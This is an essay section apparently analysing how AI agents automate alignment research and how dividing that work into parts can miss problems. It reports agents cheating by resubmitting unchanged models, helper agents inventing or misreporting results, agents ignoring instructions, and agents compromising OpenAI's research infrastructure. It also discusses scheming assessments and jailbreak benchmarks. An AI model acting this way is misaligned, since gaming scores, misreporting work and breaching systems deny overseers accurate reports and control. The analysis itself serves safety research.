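Each of the nine agents worked on the whole weak-to-strong problem and could read what the others had found, which is very different from answering Ought's 90-second questions. Developers can also give agents larger pieces as they become able to work alone for longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent an entire research question and six days to answer it. If this continues, alignment research will have fewer levels of division, and the first premise will matter less for the lower levels. But one research question is a small part of the alignment problem, so someone will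 still have to make the top-level split.

### Who chose the parts

Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the accuracy of the weak model that acts as teacher, c is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct answers, and s is the accuracy of a strong model trained with the agent's method. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4%. The agents scored 0.97 on data about which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

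The researchers also gave each agent a different direction to explore. Nine other agents without assigned directions converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers, and did worse. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that agents able to propose good directions would remove the only meaningful role people had in this research. Clark understates that role, since people also decided what to measure.

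In the study of ten failures, thirty runs that began with an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own ideas. People still supplied the list of failures, three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each, and a limit on how much general ability the retrained model could lose. Chen and colleagues picked widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show.

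OpenAI writes that "People still set our research priorities" and that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning is a minimal share of the text its agents write. That share could stay small even if agents took over the planning, because the top-level split of a huge programme can fit on one page.

Kirgis and colleagues got their research questions from the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and whether developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model built for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it can handle. The researchers who wrote the questions gave no hints about promising approaches, and the agent planned everything else.

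| Programme | Who made the top-level split | What an agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study | Researchers chose the problem, score, data and directions | Methods and workflow |
| Ten alignment failures | Researchers chose the failures, benchmarks and limits | Training methods and training data |
| Research at OpenAI | People set priorities and judge results | How to carry out the tasks it receives |
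| Two unpublished questions | The papers' authors wrote the questions | Everything below the question, including starting again |

In all four programmes people made the top-level split, and none of the published accounts describes a way for an agent to change it. This supports the first half of the second premise. The other half, that the split may be wrong somewhere that matters, is harder to test, but the study of ten failures provides weak evidence for it. Chen and colleagues used a second list of ten for later runs on two larger models, and only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty are plainly on both lists. The second list drops power seeking and adds self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance.

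Both lists are reasonable for testing whether agents can do this kind of work, and the researchers don't claim that either one covers alignment. But if a company used one of them as its plan for making a model safe, its teams would never work on problems that appear only on the other. The researchers also point out that some failures aren't on any list because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test for them. Agents that improve scores have nothing to work on in those cases.

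### Correct work on the wrong parts

The same study includes a small, deliberate example of correct work on a badly chosen part. The researchers told one team of agents to raise the score on a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of on several together. The team closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second.

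A larger test with jailbreaks, tricks for making a model comply with harmful requests, gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three new benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had followed their instructions, but the score they were told to raise was a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers discovered this because they had other benchmarks to compare.

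Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study for Anthropic's alignment blog, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". But fallible people chose the benchmarks. The paper states more carefully that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance determine whether a fix works.

A second gap concerns general ability. The best method for each of the ten failures lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods passed the researchers' check, which used 200 questions and could not distinguish a loss of less than roughly 11 to 13 points from chance. The paper acknowledges that passing this check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. If someone applied three of these methods to one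 model and the losses added up, the model could lose 30 points even though every team had stayed within its limit.

Fixing one failure can also cause another, which a score for the first alone wouldn't show. Chen and colleagues therefore had twelve agents work for a week on each of the two larger models, with all ten dimensions of the second list scored together. The score multiplied the share of dimensions that improved by their average improvement (as a geometric mean). The agents improved the ten together, which is evidence that testing parts jointly can be practical. A combined score still hides some detail, because closing a fifth of the gap on all ten dimensions gives the same 20% as closing two-fifths on five and leaving the other five unchanged.

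Agents also make ordinary mistakes, and some cheat. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. In a real programme, subtask errors like these would occur alongside any wrong split and might be the larger problem for some time. The third premise still holds, because better agents will make fewer such errors.

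### Whether an agent could object

Each agent in the study of ten failures began with a briefing that described the failure it was working on, named the benchmarks, gave the model's current score on each, and set out the rules. It also had a survey of earlier research, a forum of results from its own team, and web search. An agent working on sycophancy could easily have learned that a fix might make another failure worse, so in this respect it was better placed than the parent who books the coach.

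The mandate was much narrower. Every round ended with a trained model and a score, and the published description includes no step in which an agent could propose an eleventh failure. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 50%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scored zero. This rewarded agents for improving every benchmark on their list, but not for pointing out what the list left out.

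The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had far more freedom. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 of model use and rented computers for experiments. They could start again at any time, create helpers that had no information about the failed approaches, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

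The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours based on small experiments, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that no detector of the kind it sought could exist, a claim that one of the original authors called a "huge leap".

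The agents had enough information to change course. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its reviews raised many of the faults that the authors found later, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues relate this to a known weakness of language models, that they often don't question the premise of a request. So agents that can see the problem and are allowed to start again may still not do so.

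The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agent had to produce a paper, with no option to report that it couldn't answer the question. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, though that agent found real data where the first had mostly used artificial data. Both companies have since released stronger models.

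Agents revise their plans well when a score quickly tells them that a plan is failing. In early trials by Wen and colleagues, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one. Agents that started from a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, did much worse than agents that started from a vague direction, partly because they kept spending computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early bad results. This agrees with what Retelny and colleagues found about fixed plans for human teams. But a wrong top-level split may not produce early bad results, because the score is part of the split.

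Developers could ask each agent to report what its brief leaves out, and could reward useful reports, but someone would still have to separate the justified reports from the false alarms.

People also still intervene while agents work. In the last six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention gives someone a chance to notice that a task makes no sense. Interventions will presumably become rarer as agents improve.

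### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute examine the step of combining the results. They imagine a series of increasingly capable agents, each of which helps to study its successor. The programme ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the next agent.

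Their example is a set of ten research papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Taken as independent evidence, the ten papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if they all assume that the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants behave somewhat like people, is the right way to understand the agent, the true probability of scheming is much higher.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Before the research, the chance of scheming is 20%. An agent that isn't scheming gives a reassuring result in 90% of studies. If the theory is right, a scheming agent does so in only 30%. If the theory is wrong, the studies measure something irrelevant, and a scheming agent gives a reassuring result in 90% of them too. The theory is 90% likely to be right, and the studies share nothing else. A scheming agent therefore passes any one study with probability

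0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36,

so each reassuring result is 0.9/0.36 = 2.5 times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If all ten results are reassuring, a combiner who treats them as independent multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5 ten times, or about 9,500 in total. The chance of scheming then comes out at about 1 in 38,000.

But a safe agent passes all ten studies with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, and a scheming one with probability

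0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035.

Together, the ten results favour safety by a factor of only 10, which leaves the chance of scheming at about 1 in 41. A hundred more studies of the same kind wouldn't reduce that chance any further, because the factor can't exceed 10 while there is a one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong.

None of the ten papers contains a mistake. Each reports the correct factor, 2.5, and fully accounts for uncertainty about the theory. Because correct answers to all ten subtasks give a wrong combined answer, the error is in the split, specifically in the rule for combining the answers. The combining rule was also wrong when a company multiplied the miss rates of three safety checks.

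Whether someone combining the papers would notice a wrong split depends on what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues write that some connections are easy to identify, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internal workings. Others are unknown, and a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside fails at the same time. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these include only dependencies that someone has thought of.

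A combiner could simplify the connections by relying on fewer papers, but an agent would probably have to select them, and the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement of what matters. The researchers also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. Developers would score these by whether another agent, reading only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the original research. This would make it easier for people to keep up, but a question missing from the original research would most likely be missing from the new studies too.

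In a footnote, the paper mentions steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. This amounts to maintaining the top-level split. The paper classes it as a hard-to-supervise task, one with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people train agents to steer by rewarding the plans they approve of, the agents will learn to write plans that look complete to people but may omit what people tend to overlook. A question omitted this way is harder to discover later than an assumption shared by ten papers, because there is no paper on it to re-examine.

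Combiners do sometimes notice errors. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents invented or misreported results in their subtasks five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. The AI reviewers also found serious faults in the research design, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, saw at once which faults mattered. Nobody has yet solved the problem of aligning a system much more capable than people, so nobody could grade the agents' work on it with the same confidence.

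### Testing before deployment

Researchers who want to make AI systems more capable can usually measure what they care about, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't do the same, because it isn't safe to test whether a very capable system will cause serious harm by giving it the chance to. Alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal states, and then judge what these imply. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need agents that make these judgements reliably the first time.

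Chen and colleagues tested more thoroughly than most whether improvements carry over. They used a benchmark that the agents had never seen, models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and audits in which another AI model invents a scenario, talks to the retrained model over several turns and grades the worst behaviour. On the unseen benchmark, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model, and the audits improved in almost every case. This is good evidence that the agents' work generalises within each part of the split. But each audit checked for a failure already on the list, such as sycophancy, so these tests couldn't reveal one that nobody had listed.

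The audits also suggest that the benchmarks may not track behaviour closely. On deception, where 10 is the worst audit score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The winning method therefore showed no measurable gain over the middle one. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they leave open whether the benchmarks or the small models had reached their limit.

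The most serious objection to the sixth premise is that developers already get real feedback from the systems they use. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with strict limits. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, it also paused some training for two weeks and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This looks like a revision of a top-level split, because it changed when safety work happens and what evidence that work must produce. People could discover the problem and reorganise the work because the damage was limited.

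This kind of feedback concerns existing systems. If a split works for today's agent but omits something that matters only for a more capable one, today's agent passes every test, as it would if the split were complete. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan to reduce this risk by making each new agent only slightly more capable than the last, but some risk remains. If each step had a 2% chance of making an adequate split inadequate without any visible sign, the chance of this happening within ten steps would be about 18%.

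Chen and colleagues tried something close to one such step. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one common index (158 against 156). The agent tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which needed only around 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on alignment. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The researchers caution that the score covers only the ten failures they measured and that they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each test slow and expensive.

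### What automation makes worse and what it makes better

Human researchers also work within wrong splits. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light needed a medium, the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of a whole field's poor judgement, which lasted until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A careful measurement of some property of the aether could have been correct by its own standard and still have answered a question that made no sense. Physics recovered because others could test the idea and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. Every premise except perhaps the first could also apply to alignment research done entirely by people.

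One way automation makes the problem worse is that agents tend to choose the same approach. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95% of those for power seeking taught it to prefer one answer over another. A team of five agents that started from five different human ideas explored more widely than teams with a single shared idea, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. If splitters that run on the same model converge in a similar way, comparing two of their splits will often fail to reveal an error.

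The volume of work is another problem, because people can't check thousands of methods by repeating them, and reviewers who must approve a lot of work quickly are more likely to miss mistakes. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file whose name identifies it as one, which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Future alignment methods may also rest on arguments that people can't follow, so people couldn't judge the parts or how they fit together.

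On the other hand, an agent can read far more of the whole than a human specialist can. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing results between agents. The best was to copy everything into each agent's workspace, which let agents come across relevant findings they wouldn't have known to search for. That could expose the weak form of a hidden split error. But agents may not use what they read. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, agents acknowledged their instructions about exploration and paper length early on and later ignored them.

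Automated research also leaves better records. In the study of ten failures, an agent had to write a short paper describing each method before it saw any results, and nobody could change the paper afterwards. Wen and colleagues note that their agents recorded failed attempts by default, while human researchers rarely publish theirs. If someone later finds that a split was wrong, researchers can use records like these to find which results depended on it, and agents can repeat that work in days.

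Trying rival splits also becomes affordable. Five programmes the size of the weak-to-strong study would cost about $90,000, so a laboratory could ask five people to divide the same problem independently and give each division to its own team of agents. To keep the five separate, the laboratory would have to stop the teams from reading one another's results, which may slow them down. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one team working on sycophancy, its best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with the forum, but they ran each setup only once, so the difference could be chance.
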